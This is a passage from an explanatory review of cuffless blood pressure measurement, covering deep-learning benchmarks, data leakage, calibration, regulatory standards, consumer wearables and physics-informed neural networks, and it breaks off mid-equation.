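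High blood pressure affects more than a billion adults, and Garrett and colleagues cite an estimate that at least half of people with the condition are undiagnosed. Doctors diagnose it with an inflatable arm cuff over at least two visits. Some patients also wear an automatic cuff for 24 hours, because the difference between day and night pressure is a strong predictor of cardiovascular risk. But it inflates every 30 to 60 minutes, which disturbs their sleep. A ring or watch that measured blood pressure would avoid this, and many people already wear one.

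A deep-learning model for this task estimates blood pressure from the sensor signal without any description of the circulation. Its input is a list of 1,250 numbers, which is ten seconds of signal at 125 readings per second. The network slides short filters along the list to detect shapes, such as the steep rise at the start of a beat, then combines these shapes in later layers and averages over the recording. It outputs the systolic pressure (the peak of each beat) and the diastolic pressure (the low point between beats). Training adjusts the network to bring both closer to the arterial-line readings.

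### Five networks on seen and unseen patients

In *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025) trained five networks on only the light signal from the PulseDB hospital recordings. LeNet1D is a small, shallow network. XResNet1d50 and XResNet1d101 are much deeper and have connections that skip layers. Inception1D applies filters of several widths in parallel, and S4 is designed to track patterns across long sequences.

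One test used new segments from the 2,494 people in the training data. Another used 279 people who were not among the 2,217 in its training set. The hardest used 242 new people, chosen to include many very high and very low readings, following the standard for blood pressure devices. The table gives the mean absolute error for systolic pressure in mmHg, which is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.

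| Model | People seen in training | New people | New people, more extreme pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the median | 16.7 | 16.5 | 25.5 |
| LeNet1D | 14.7 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| XResNet1d50 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| XResNet1d101 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Inception1D | 10.4 | 13.7 | 18.2 |
| S4 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 19.6 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the best model, 9.0 mmHg "with subject-specific calibration" and 13.9 without. The calibrated model was trained on about 325 labelled segments from each person, or 54 minutes of arterial-line data, and tested on a random sample of segments from the same people. This is a record-level split, so "calibration" is a generous term for it, and a wearer at home could not supply nearly that much data.

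The deep networks' errors were 4 to 5 mmHg lower than LeNet1D's on people in the training data, but on new people all five networks were within 0.5 mmHg of each other. The deep networks used their extra capacity mostly to fit individuals. On new people, the best network's error was only 17% lower than that of a constant guess.

A model may not need to read much from the pulse to reach an error of 9.4 mmHg either. Wang and colleagues, who built PulseDB, report that a person's systolic readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of about 11.9 mmHg. If those readings are roughly normally distributed, a model that recognised each person and always predicted that person's average would have a mean absolute error of about 9.5 mmHg. The score is therefore no evidence that the networks can follow changes in pressure, though this does not prove that they work by recognising people.

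### Other hospitals, other pressures

Moulaeifard and colleagues also tested XResNet1d101 on four external collections. Sensors and UCI come from earlier work on the Boston hospital's recordings. BCG covers 40 mostly healthy people. PPGBP covers 218 people with cardiovascular conditions, and its recordings are only 2.1 seconds long.

The abstract reports systolic errors of 10.0 to 18.6 mmHg on these collections. Those are the results from the best of nine training sets for each collection, chosen after seeing the test errors, but the best result on UCI was 19.7. A developer has to pick one model in advance. The model that scored 10.0 on BCG, trained on surgical patients from Seoul, had errors of 18.5 on Sensors, 25.1 on UCI and 18.7 on PPGBP. Models trained only on Boston patients had errors of 33 to 45 mmHg on all three. Two of those three collections come from the same Boston hospital,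 so the cause is probably not just a difference in patients, and the way researchers selected and processed the recordings may also matter.

Results also depend on how much blood pressure varies in the test group. In BCG the standard deviation is 15 mmHg, so always predicting the group's average would give an error of about 12 mmHg if the distribution is bell-shaped. An error of 10.0 mmHg is only modestly better. In the test with more extreme pressures, most models' predictions were more than 10 mmHg too low on average, because the training patients had lower pressures than the test patients.

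Moulaeifard and colleagues found that error tended to be higher on collections whose pressure distributions differed more from the training set's. They tried to correct for this by reweighting the training examples. If 10% of the readings in the target group but only 2% of those in the training set lie between 150 and 160 mmHg, each training example in that band counts five times. Every example counts at least once. The method requires the target group's pressure distribution but not individual labels.

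On the external collections, reweighting lowered the systolic error by 2.66 mmHg on average, but it helped in only 40 of 72 comparisons. The error fell by about 10 mmHg for models trained on Boston patients alone, which had done worst, while the published differences for the other six training sets average out to an increase of about 1.2 mmHg. The best cases were useful, such as a drop from 26.8 to 17.2 mmHg on PPGBP for one Seoul model. But reweighting can only shift the pressures a network tends to predict, so it gives the network no new way to tell apart two people with the same pulse shape and different pressures.

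### More training, but only on familiar patients

Wang and colleagues showed directly how the gap between seen and new patients develops. They trained an 18-layer network on 902,160 segments of the light signal and the heart's electrical signal from 2,506 people. After each full pass through the training data, they tested it on held-out segments from the same people and on segments from 279 new people. The two test groups had almost identical pressure distributions, so a mismatch in pressures can't explain a difference in their results.

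At first the network predicted about the average pressure for everyone. Then its error fell both on people it had trained on and on new people, as it learned patterns that held for people in general. The error on new people reached its lowest point within the first 20 passes through the training data and then began to rise, while the error on people it had trained on kept falling until training stopped after 100 passes. In the later passes, the network learned patterns specific to the people in the training set. Stopping early avoids the rise in error on new people but does not reduce the lowest error the network reaches on them.

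In PulseDB, differences between people account for roughly 60% of the variance in systolic pressure. By the effective sample size formula, the 902,160 training segments are therefore equivalent to only about 4,000 independent observations. That is still far more than a small study could collect, yet the gap remained. Five quite different networks trained on more than 2,000 people all had errors of about 14 mmHg, which suggests that a shortage of patients is no longer the main limit, though a much larger or more varied group might narrow the gap.

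Among 15 of the studies that Wang and colleagues compiled, those with more people tended to report a wider spread of errors. One study of 39 people reported a standard deviation of 1.3 mmHg for its systolic errors, and another of 1,131 people reported 15.7 mmHg. Leakage would produce this pattern if it improved the results of small studies most, but the studies also differ in their data and methods. Leakage is hard to avoid in the widely used UCI collection, which has no patient identifiers, so nobody can reliably divide it by patient. Papers that use it give the number of people as anything from 942 to 12,000.

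### Leakage, filtering and missing information

Mehta and colleagues repeated a published method under three data splits. The method, PPG2ABP, is a network that turns the light signal into a full pressure curve. Its developers had cut each recording into ten-second windows that overlapped by five seconds, then divided the windows at random, so some test windows shared half their signal with a training window. Under that split, the standard deviation of the systolic errors was 8.0 mmHg, almost good enough for the device standard. It rose to 16.2 mmHg when Mehta and colleagues kept each recording whole but allowed recordings from one patient in both the training and test sets, and to 23.1 mmHg when they split the data by patient.

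Data cleaning can make the task easier too. Some researchers had discarded systolic pressures above 150 or 165 mmHg as outliers, although doctors class 160 to 179 as moderate hypertension. The error spread of Mehta and colleagues' own network fell from 15.8 to 12.4 mmHg when they narrowed the range of pressures from 65–200 to 75–150 mmHg. Strictly filtering out noisy signals cut the error by about 30% but discarded 63% of the data. A watch on a moving wrist will produce many of the signals that such a filter rejects.

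Even with clean data and a patient-level split, the light signal may not contain enough information to determine pressure. Mehta and colleagues found a multi-valued mapping factor of 33.2% in the hospital data, meaning that 33.2% of two-second windows closely matched another window from the same patient whose systolic pressure differed by more than 8 mmHg. For matches from a different patient, the share was 15.0%. The same-patient figure is more worrying, because a reference reading that corrects for a patient's stiff arteries does not help when that patient's pulse looks the same at two pressures.

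Their 9.8% figure for mutual information came from a second dataset and already included the timing of the heart's electrical signal. In the hospital data, hand-picked features of the pulse gave 9.5% and features that a network extracted gave 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for heart rate.

These figures probably understate what is possible, since two seconds hold only two or three beats and compressing a waveform into a few features loses detail. Mehta and colleagues say they have not proved the task impossible, and that better sensors might capture more. Still, their result agrees with the benchmark, where larger networks did almost no better on new people.

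### The case for calibration, and its costs

Calibration with a few cuff readings reduces errors. In a study of 1,249 people by Xing and colleagues, which Garrett and colleagues review, it reduced the standard deviation of the systolic errors from 13.6 to 9.5 mmHg in people under 50, and from 15.5 to 11.2 mmHg in older people. It also removed an average error of 5.5 mmHg in the older group.

But a calibrated model can score well by repeating the reference reading. Mehta and colleagues tested this by using the average pressure in the first three windows of each recording as the prediction for the rest. This constant guess had an error spread of 8.6 mmHg, smaller than their network's 9.8 when corrected with the first window's reading and 10.9 without correction. The recordings lasted six minutes on average, and pressure rarely changes much in that time. Over longer periods, the corrected network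 did well for the first few days and then deteriorated quickly.

The Microsoft Aurora project studied the same question in 1,125 people wearing sensors. Garrett and colleagues reported that adding the light signal improved the estimates little or not at all over a model that used only the initial calibration and the time of day. This is probably the strongest evidence against current devices, because it comes from a large group outside intensive care and compares the sensor with the right baseline.

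Studies of commercial devices found related problems. A Samsung watch gave readings biased towards its calibration value. Aktiia's wristband recorded an average night-time fall in systolic pressure of 5 mmHg, while a 24-hour cuff recorded 18 mmHg. BioBeat, another wearable, gave a 24-hour average that agreed closely with a cuff's, but its individual systolic readings could differ from the cuff's by 15 mmHg in either direction.

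Calibration also means the user still needs a cuff. Cohen and Brady (2025), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the American Heart Association's scientific statement on cuffless devices, point out that most devices need regular recalibration, and that their accuracy depends on the cuff, how well the user handles it and how often they recalibrate. That partly defeats the purpose of a cuffless device, and a person who owns an accurate cuff can use it to check their pressure.

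### Standards written for cuffs

In 2018, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, the European Society of Hypertension and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) agreed on the main international standard. It requires at least 85 participants, with three device readings each. The mean error must be within 5 mmHg of zero, with a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg. A second criterion limits the spread of the errors after averaging them for each person. If errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 8 mmHg corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 6.4 mmHg. The benchmark's mean absolute error of 14.0 mmHg on new people would correspond to a standard deviation of about 17.5 mmHg, more than twice the limit.

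These rules suit a cuff, which measures the pressure afresh each time. A newly calibrated cuffless device can pass while the participant sits still, because the pressure is close to the calibration reading. The test does not show whether the device would detect a rise a week later. In 2023 the European Society of Hypertension therefore recommended six tests for cuffless devices, including tests during sleep and after a change in treatment. By late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared two devices that rely only on light, from BioBeat and Aktiia. Garrett and colleagues note that both were cleared under standards designed for cuffs.

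The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*, addresses much of this. It keeps the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg but applies them separately to each of three tests. The static test checks accuracy soon after setup. The stability test covers the whole period for which the maker claims accuracy, so a device sold as accurate for 28 days after calibration needs testing around day 14 and again on day 28. In the change test, at least 30% of readings must come after a large rise in pressure and at least 30% after a large fall, where "large" means at least 15 mmHg for systolic pressure. A device that repeats its calibration value would fail. The FDA also recommends 85 additional participants for each special group the device is meant for, such as people over 50 or pregnant women. The draft is not binding, and makers can propose other methods.

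ISO is preparing its own standard for cuffless devices that give separate readings, *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2026), which was still a committee draft in August. In *Letter to the Editor* (February 2026), Alpert, Sola and Friedman defend plans to base it on laboratory tests like those for cuffs, arguing that almost four decades of such testing have produced useful devices. Two of the three have ties to Aktiia. The testing record comes from cuffs, so it is weak evidence about devices whose accuracy can drift after calibration.

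### Medical societies and the market

Cohen and Brady write that the accuracy and clinical usefulness of cuffless devices remain uncertain, and that even FDA-cleared devices need their validation checked before use on patients. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices*, a European Society of Cardiology statement by Parati, Ochoa and colleagues (2026), advises against using them for clinical decisions because validation is insufficient. Parati and colleagues still see promise in using the devices to track blood pressure at night and to find hypertension where clinics are scarce.

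Consumer products are spreading regardless. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* that the FDA may now leave optical blood pressure estimates out of medical device review if they are solely for wellness. The agency had earlier objected to Blood Pressure Insights, a feature made by the fitness-band company Whoop. In a letter quoted in Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance*, it told the company that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension". Yesil Science's *Whoop Settles Blood Pressure Dispute With FDA* reported in August 2026 that the two sides had settled.

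Aguilar (2026) reported in *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight* that, by May, companies including Oura and Samsung were taking advantage of the looser FDA rules. *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise* (Vargas, 2026) describes the $399 Signal Ring, which its maker markets as giving systolic and diastolic readings without calibration. The ring had no FDA clearance, and the maker had not published its clinical results.

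In October 2026 the FDA cleared a ring from Happy Health that measures blood pressure without cuff calibration. Yesil (2026) calls it the first of its kind in *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring*. The company compared the ring with arterial lines in 85 patients. The benchmark networks would fail this kind of test, so the clearance suggests that calibration-free measurement may be feasible with other sensors or methods. Yesil attributes the readings to "direct optical and biophysical sensors" but gives no error figures, and cautions that a trial of 85 patients does not prove the ring works in long-term daily use.

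## Blood pressure from 15 volunteers, with a physics-based loss

The networks in the previous section learned from labelled signals alone. In *Physics-informed neural networks for modeling physiological time series*, Sel, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) added a second term, which they call physics-based, to the training loss. They report that this let a network learn one person's blood pressure from about one-fifteenth as many labels. Most of their evidence comes from people whose data the network had already processed, so it has limited bearing on new patients.

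### The pulse as a change in resistance

The sensor uses electricity rather than light. It sends a weak, high-frequency current through the skin between two electrodes and measures the voltage between two others. This gives the bioimpedance, the tissue's resistance to the current. Blood conducts electricity better than the tissue around it, so the bioimpedance drops by 0.05 to 0.1 ohm, from a baseline of 20 to 100 ohms, whenever a pulse of blood widens the artery underneath.

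For every heartbeat, a program extracts three features from this signal. The first is the size of the drop, which reflects how far the artery widens. The second is one divided by the time between the main drop and a smaller one that follows it, when part of the pulse bounces back from the point where the artery branches. This time is shorter in a stiff artery because the pulse travels faster. The third is the heart rate.

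The echo depends on the speed of the pulse, which by a known law is $\sqrt{Eh/(D\rho)}$, where $E$ is the stiffness of the artery wall, $h$ its thickness, $D$ the artery's diameter and $\rho$ the density of blood. Stiffness rises with pressure, so a faster pulse usually means a higher pressure. Sel and colleagues give this formula but do not use it in training, because a wearable sensor cannot measure $E$, $h$ or $D$ for each person.

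The 15 volunteers came from three earlier experiments by the same group. Six wore graphene tattoo electrodes on the wrist, five wore a wristband and four wore a ring. All 15 were 19 to 31 years old, and only one was a woman. They all put a hand in ice-cold water to raise their blood pressure, and 11 also squeezed a hand gripper. The labels came from a medical-grade finger cuff that tracks pressure beat by beat. Most systolic readings were between 104 and 205 mmHg, a wide range for healthy young people.

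### Comparing each heartbeat with the one before

The small network passes the bioimpedance curve of one heartbeat through two layers of filters, combines the result with the three features and outputs a single pressure. Sel and colleagues trained separate networks for systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse pressure, the difference between them.

The extra loss uses a Taylor expansion of the network around the previous heartbeat. Let $f(x_i, u_i)$ be the network's prediction for heartbeat $i$, where $x_i$ is the bioimpedance curve and $u_{i,1}, u_{i,2}, u_{i,3}$ are the features. Automatic differentiation gives the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature. The expansion uses these slopes to estimate the pressure at the next heartbeat, and the residual is the gap between that estimate and what the network predicts there:

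$$h_i = f(x_{i+1},u_{i+1}) - \left[f(x_i,u_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_k}\bigg|_{i}\,(u_{i+1,k}-u_{i,k})\right].$$

Suppose the network predicts 120 mmHg at a heart rate of 70, with a slope of 0.5 mmHg per beat per minute. If the next heartbeat comes at a rate of 72 and the other features stay the same, the expansion gives 121 mmHg. If the network predicts 125 mmHg for that heartbeat, the residual is 4 mmHg.

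The full objective adds the mean squared residual over all $R$ heartbeats to the usual error on the $S$ labelled ones, with weights of 10 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(f(x_i,u_i)-y_i\right)^2 + \frac{10}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R-1}h_i^2.$$

With these weights, the label error is still about ten times larger than the extra loss at the start of training, so early training mainly fits the labels and brings the predictions into the right range. The extra loss matters more as the label error falls.

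This loss can be zero for a network that is badly wrong. Take any function that is linear in the features,

$$f = a + b_1u_1 + b_2u_2 + b_3u_3.$$

Its slopes are $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ everywhere, so the bracket in the residual equals $a + b_1u_{i+1,1} + b_2u_{i+1,2} + b_3u_{i+1,3}$. This is the prediction at the next heartbeat, so the residual is zero for any values of $a$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. A network that always predicts 120 mmHg has zero loss, and so does one whose predicted pressure falls by 50 mmHg for every extra beat per minute. By contrast, only exponential decays with the right time constant satisfied the equation for falling pressure between heartbeats.

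For curved functions the loss is usually small, because consecutive heartbeats have similar features. If $f = cu^2$ for a single feature $u$, the residual is $c(\Delta u)^2$, where $\Delta u$ is the change in $u$ from one heartbeat to the next. The loss therefore mainly penalizes sudden jumps. It also penalizes changes that come from the bioimpedance curve $x$, because the expansion has terms only for the three features. This pushes the network to use those features to follow pressure from one heartbeat to the next.

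This helps to explain why a few labels can be enough for one person. A linear function of three features has four unknown numbers, so four accurate labels at sufficiently different heartbeats would determine it. Real readings are noisy and the true relationship is curved, so the network needs more. Sel and colleagues trained networks on one volunteer with increasing numbers of labels and found that the typical error in systolic pressure stayed below 10 mmHg with more than ten labels. This was an easy case, because they had picked a volunteer whose drop in bioimpedance correlated in size with systolic pressure at 0.9.

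### Whether this counts as physics

Sel and colleagues argue that no general equation connects a wearable sensor's signal to blood pressure. Formulas based on pulse speed need frequent recalibration because arteries differ between people. Heart rate can rise or fall as pressure rises, depending on which nerves dominate. A Taylor expansion can adapt to each person because the network learns the slopes. It assumes that the artery's properties change little from one heartbeat to the next. The loss contains little beyond this assumption, which is physiologically reasonable. Other researchers have since built flow equations into training on wrist bioimpedance (*Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models*, 2026).

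The physics-based loss would have been just as low with the signs of the slopes reversed, so the network must have learned the signs from the labels. For the same volunteer, the bioimpedance drop got smaller as systolic pressure rose during the cold-water test, probably because the cold narrowed the arteries in the hand and wrist, so the slope for that feature was negative. The slope for heart rate was positive at lower pressures and negative at higher ones. Both patterns are plausible, and they were consistent when the volunteer repeated the test.

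CREATIS-Myriad's *Medical PINN* (2024), a review of the paper on a research laboratory's blog, criticizes the paper for containing no physical equation and calls the term "physics-informed" abusive. It suggests "theory-trained" instead, though the theory is also hard to name. Zhao and colleagues' review of the field counts a blood pressure network that uses the Taylor loss as a PINN, even though the network has no governing equation. The label "physics-informed" is therefore a poor guide to what a paper has built into its network. "Smoothness penalty on physiological features" would be a more accurate name for the Taylor loss.

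The choice of features seems to matter. Sel and colleagues replaced the three features in the loss with three of the network's own internal values. Training then failed to converge for some volunteers, and for the others the typical error rose by a factor of 1.9 for systolic pressure, 2.0 for diastolic and 3.2 for pulse pressure. They conclude that the features must be physiologically relevant. The experiment only partly supports this, because the internal values change throughout training, whereas a heartbeat's measured heart rate stays the same. A fairer control would have used three fixed features unrelated to blood pressure. A plain penalty on jumps between consecutive predictions would also be a useful comparison.

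Adding second-order terms to the expansion lowered the typical error by only about 2%, as expected if consecutive heartbeats are so similar that these terms hardly matter.

### One network per volunteer

In the main experiment, Sel and colleagues trained a separate network for each volunteer. They divided the person's pressure range into steps of 1 mmHg and randomly picked one labelled sample from each. For someone with 1,000 samples and a systolic pressure between 120 and 160 mmHg, that gives 40 samples for training and 960 for testing. They trained the same network with and without the physics-based loss, and stopped both when the error on the training labels reached the same level. The table gives the mean error and standard deviation in mmHg.

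| Pressure | With the extra loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic | 1.3 ± 7.6 | 1.8 ± 14.4 |
| Diastolic | 0.6 ± 6.4 | 0.5 ± 10.1 |
| Pulse pressure | 2.2 ± 6.1 | 2.4 ± 10.9 |

The extra loss nearly halved the spread of the systolic errors and brought it just under the 8 mmHg limit for blood pressure devices. With all volunteers pooled, it raised the correlation between predicted and true systolic pressure from 0.73 to 0.90. Part of that correlation comes from differences between people, so the average correlation within each volunteer is a better measure of whether a network follows changes in pressure. The extra loss raised that average from 0.61 to 0.81.

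The network without the extra loss is a weak baseline because it overfitted with so few labels. Sel and colleagues note that its test error grew if training went on too long. They also compared their method with three older ones, including AdaBoost and a random forest, and trained some of these on 75% or 88% of each person's labels. The factor of 15 comes from this comparison. For systolic pressure, the older methods had a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 8.9 to 10.8 mmHg, against 7.1 for the network with the extra loss. The new method therefore did better with far fewer labels, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests. Four other deep networks had errors of 11.8 to 16.5 mmHg with few labels, though Sel and colleagues set aside a fifth of those labels to decide when to stop training.

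The design makes the test easy. Training and test samples come from the same person and are mixed in time. Each sample is an average over three heartbeats, and neighbouring samples share one heartbeat, so a test sample can contain a heartbeat from a training sample. In the example of 1,000 samples, which has one label for every 25 samples, someone could estimate many of the missing pressures without a sensor by drawing a line between the nearest labels. All eight rival models used the sensor, so the comparison does not show how well this would work.

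Training also applies the extra loss to all of a person's heartbeats, including the test ones. The loss does not use the test labels, but it lets the network adjust to the test signals before the test. Sel and colleagues disclose this, and the method is a legitimate way to fill gaps in an existing recording. A watch, however, would have to predict pressure from heartbeats that occur after training ends.

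The method also requires knowing the pressure of every sample in order to pick one from each 1 mmHg step. Training used 15 times fewer labels, but the experiment still measured pressure for every sample. A user with an ordinary cuff could not choose readings this way, and would rarely have any at the highest pressures without a stimulus such as ice water. The volunteer in the detailed analysis had 65 systolic labels out of 878 samples, and taking 65 cuff readings over a range of about 65 mmHg would be a heavy burden for a home user.

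In another test, the training labels came only from the low and high ends of each person's pressure range and the test samples from the middle. The systolic error was −1.3 ± 7.0 mmHg, and the best competing model's spread was 1.5 times as large. The test samples lay between the training samples, where a nearly linear function does best, although Sel and colleagues describe them as outside the training distribution. A doctor would care more about how the network performs when a patient's pressure rises above the training range.

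### Leaving one volunteer out

In the experiment most relevant to new patients, the network was trained on 14 volunteers and tested on the fifteenth, and this was repeated for each person. The network also received the test person's first, last, lowest and highest readings for calibration. The systolic error was 0.2 ± 12.1 mmHg and the diastolic error 1.6 ± 8.7 mmHg. The best rival models had spreads 1.3 and 1.1 times as large, or roughly 16 and 10 mmHg.

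The network with the extra loss again performed best, but both of its spreads were above the limit of 8 mmHg. Its systolic spread was 12.1 mmHg when it had only four labels from the person, compared with 7.6 mmHg when it had labels from across the person's own range. This fits the design of the loss, which lets the slopes $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ take any value and so provides no information about a new person's slopes. The network has to infer them from the 14 other volunteers or from the four calibration readings.

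Those four readings include the lowest and highest, which give the person's whole range, but a user can't know which readings these will be until the recording is over. Sel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more realistic test is needed. Someone who knows the range can also guess its midpoint every time. If a person's readings were spread evenly over 40 mmHg, this guess would have an error spread of about 11.5 mmHg, and over 65 mmHg, about 19. An error spread of 12.1 mmHg could therefore be much better than guessing or no better at all, depending on how much each volunteer's pressure varied.

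Sel and colleagues also scaled the signals and pressures using averages that included the person left out, a small leak that probably had little effect on the error.

The result is also imprecise because the test included only 15 people, a limitation that Sel and colleagues acknowledge. They arranged for a wide range of pressures, but nearly all the participants were young men. The study included no older people with stiff arteries, and stiffness changes the relationship between the features and the pressure.

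### Later networks on similar data

*PITN* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Taylor loss and the separate network for each person, but changes the rest. The network folds the signal into a two-dimensional grid to compare the same phase across repeated cycles. It also trains on slightly distorted copies of the signals, with an additional loss that encourages similar internal representations for heartbeats with similar pressures. Training uses one label for every 0.5 mmHg, twice as many as in the main experiment by Sel and colleagues.

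Wang, Qi and colleagues also reran the earlier network on two of the same datasets, which is the nearest thing to a replication. Its systolic root-mean-square error was 12.8 mmHg on the wrist tattoos and 8.7 on the ring, while the original paper reported an average of 7.1 over its three datasets. The rerun used a single channel of the tattoo sensor where the original combined several, which may explain the larger error on the tattoos. The original result may also have depended on tuning that the rerun did not reproduce. Their own network reached 11.0 mmHg on the tattoos and 6.7 on the ring. They tested each of their additions by removing it, but they did not do this for the Taylor loss, so the experiment does not show how much the loss contributes.

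They also tried data from 30 people in a third dataset, using the light signal and a radar sensor. With the light signal, the systolic error was only 3.5 mmHg, but the correlation with the true pressure was 0.44. Such a small error with such a weak correlation suggests that the volunteers' pressure hardly changed. TimesNet, a general-purpose network without physiological features, had an error of 4.3 mmHg and a correlation of 0.22.

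*BP-DeepONet* (Li, Tai and Chan, 2024) used real governing equations. Its neural operator takes four seconds of the light signal and the heart's electrical signal, and outputs the pressure and flow at every point along a 25 cm stretch of artery that ends at the wrist. The loss penalises violations of the conservation of mass and momentum. At the wrist, it also penalises departures from an equation that treats the vessels beyond as a combination of resistance and elastic storage, like the balloon with a narrow outlet. The network is built so that every curve it outputs repeats exactly with each heartbeat. One version uses the same artery constants for everyone. The other uses a second, small network to estimate the constants for each recording, within 20% of textbook values.

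The mean absolute error for systolic pressure was 5.1 mmHg with shared constants and 4.9 with individual ones. The small difference suggests that the constants matter little for the pressure at the wrist. This is as expected, because for almost any repeating pressure curve at the wrist, the equations have a solution further up the artery that would produce it. The equations therefore do little to correct a wrong prediction at the wrist, the only place with labels. Their main benefit is to extend the prediction to places without labels. Li and colleagues checked those predictions against a copy of the network that they had tuned further to the equations, so they tested whether the two networks agree but not whether the pressure is right.

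Li and colleagues trained on 75% of their 12,000 subjects and tested on the rest, but these "subjects" are probably recordings, so some patients may be in both sets. The data came from a preprocessed collection of intensive-care recordings, and the number of subjects matches the highest count that papers give for the UCI collection, which has no patient identifiers. Li and colleagues also used the first 15% of each test recording for calibration. The recordings last at most ten minutes, so the network is calibrated on up to a minute and a half of a person's arterial-line data and then predicts that person's pressure for a few minutes. Mehta and colleagues had found that repeating an early reading was hard to beat over a similar period.

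Delrio, Randazzo and colleagues ran a much stricter test with similar equations in *Toward Non-Invasive Calibration-Free Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026). Their network uses the light signal and the heart's electrical signal to estimate 12 numbers for each eight-second window, such as small-vessel resistance and arterial elasticity, along with the pressure and flow between the heart and the fingertip. They trained it on 36,080 windows from intensive-care patients and tested it without calibration on 1,216 people from a different hospital database. The mean absolute error was 15.8 mmHg for systolic pressure and 10.4 mmHg for diastolic.

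That is no better than networks without physics, which had systolic errors of about 14 mmHg on new people in the PulseDB benchmark, although the test groups differ and a change of hospital makes the task harder. In these equations, the pressure level depends on blood flow and vessel resistance, and the network has to estimate both from the same two signals. Delrio and colleagues write that the method does not meet the device standard and is not ready for clinical use. They add that their training database has no explicit patient identifiers, so the same patient may appear in both the training and test parts of their internal splits, but this does not affect the test on the other database.

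Personal models also remain common. Aloui and Landry (2026), in *A Dual-Output Physiology-Informed Neural Network Architecture*, fit a network to 15 minutes of one person's data. The model includes an S-shaped curve that relates pressure to the light signal through four constants specific to that person. This curve is a more specific constraint than the Taylor loss, but every new user would still have to supply 15 minutes of reference pressure readings.

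The table shows how much data from the test person each network received. The error measures differ. A mean absolute error is typically about 0.8 times the standard deviation or root-mean-square error of the same predictions.

| Study | Test people | Data from the test person used to fit the network | Systolic error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sel and colleagues, personal networks | 15 | One label per 1 mmHg, all unlabelled signals | 1.3 ± 7.6 |
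| Sel and colleagues, one person left out | 15 | Four readings, including the lowest and highest | 0.2 ± 12.1 |
| Wang, Qi and colleagues, wrist tattoos | 6 | One label per 0.5 mmHg | 11.0 (root mean square) |
| Wang, Qi and colleagues, ring | 5 | One label per 0.5 mmHg | 6.7 (root mean square) |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,000 recordings before filtering | First 15% of the recording | 4.9–5.1 (mean absolute) |
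| Delrio and colleagues | 1,216 | None | 15.8 (mean absolute) |

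## A smartwatch trained on the equations of blood flow

The Taylor loss in the previous section contains no equation of blood flow. Crandall, Schuessler, Bělík and colleagues criticize it for this in *Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models*, and train a network that must satisfy the flow equations of an elastic artery. The network's input is bioimpedance from a smartwatch they built with four dry steel electrodes in the back of its case. They collected data from 75 healthy people and 86 outpatients, a much larger and more varied group than 15 young volunteers. They call the method calibration-free, but nearly all of their published results come from people whose labelled data were also in the training set.

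### From arterial pressure to a signal at the wrist

Each pulse lowers the wrist's electrical resistance by widening the radial artery, as it did in the experiments with 15 volunteers. The pulse also speeds up the flow, which lines up the red blood cells and stretches them slightly. Red cells conduct poorly at the frequency the watch uses, and current passes between them more easily when they lie along the artery. In simulations, this alignment contributed 15.5% to the blood's conductivity and the stretching contributed 2.8%.

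For a cylinder of blood with length $L$, radius $a$ and conductivity $\sigma$, the resistance from end to end is

$$R = \frac{L}{\sigma\,\pi a^2},$$

so a wider artery and more conductive blood both lower it. A real wrist is more complicated because the current also spreads through skin, fat and muscle. Crandall and colleagues therefore built a forward model in stages. Simplified equations of flow in elastic tubes give the pressure, the blood velocity and the movement of the artery wall. Maxwell–Fricke theory, which describes conduction through a fluid full of particles, turns the flow into a conductivity. Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism then give the resistance at the skin above an artery buried in muscle.

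They ran this model with hundreds of thousands of combinations of bodily properties to find which ones matter. Pressure and artery radius most affected when in the heartbeat the resistance was lowest and highest. But the size of the pulse and the average resistance depended most on the artery's radius and on where the electrodes sat relative to it. In the outpatients, the pulse was about 0.03 ohm on a baseline of about 24 ohms. In a more detailed simulation of the forearm, moving the electrodes by up to 10 mm changed the resistance by 10% on average, some 80 times the size of the pulse. Crandall and colleagues call the design robust to such shifts, but the average resistance seems to reflect a person's anatomy and how they wear the watch more than their blood pressure.

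### A network that fills in the artery

Recovering the pressure from the wrist signal is an inverse problem, and the network that solves it has two parts. The first, the signal encoder, compresses the resistance over five consecutive heartbeats, the length of a heartbeat and the average resistance into 47 numbers. The second takes these numbers, a time $t$ and a position in the artery, given by the distance $z$ along it and $r$ from its centre. It outputs the pressure $p$ at that point and the blood's velocity along the artery, $u_z$, and outwards, $u_r$. An ordinary PINN represents one solution for one patient, whereas this network uses the same weights for everybody and the 47 numbers select the solution.

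The physics loss penalises violations of the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of momentum and mass in a fluid. For flow along an artery, with blood density $\rho$ and viscosity $\mu$, they are

$$\rho\,\frac{D u_z}{D t} = -\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}+\mu\,\nabla^2 u_z,$$

$$\frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial (r\,u_r)}{\partial r}+\frac{\partial u_z}{\partial z}=0,$$

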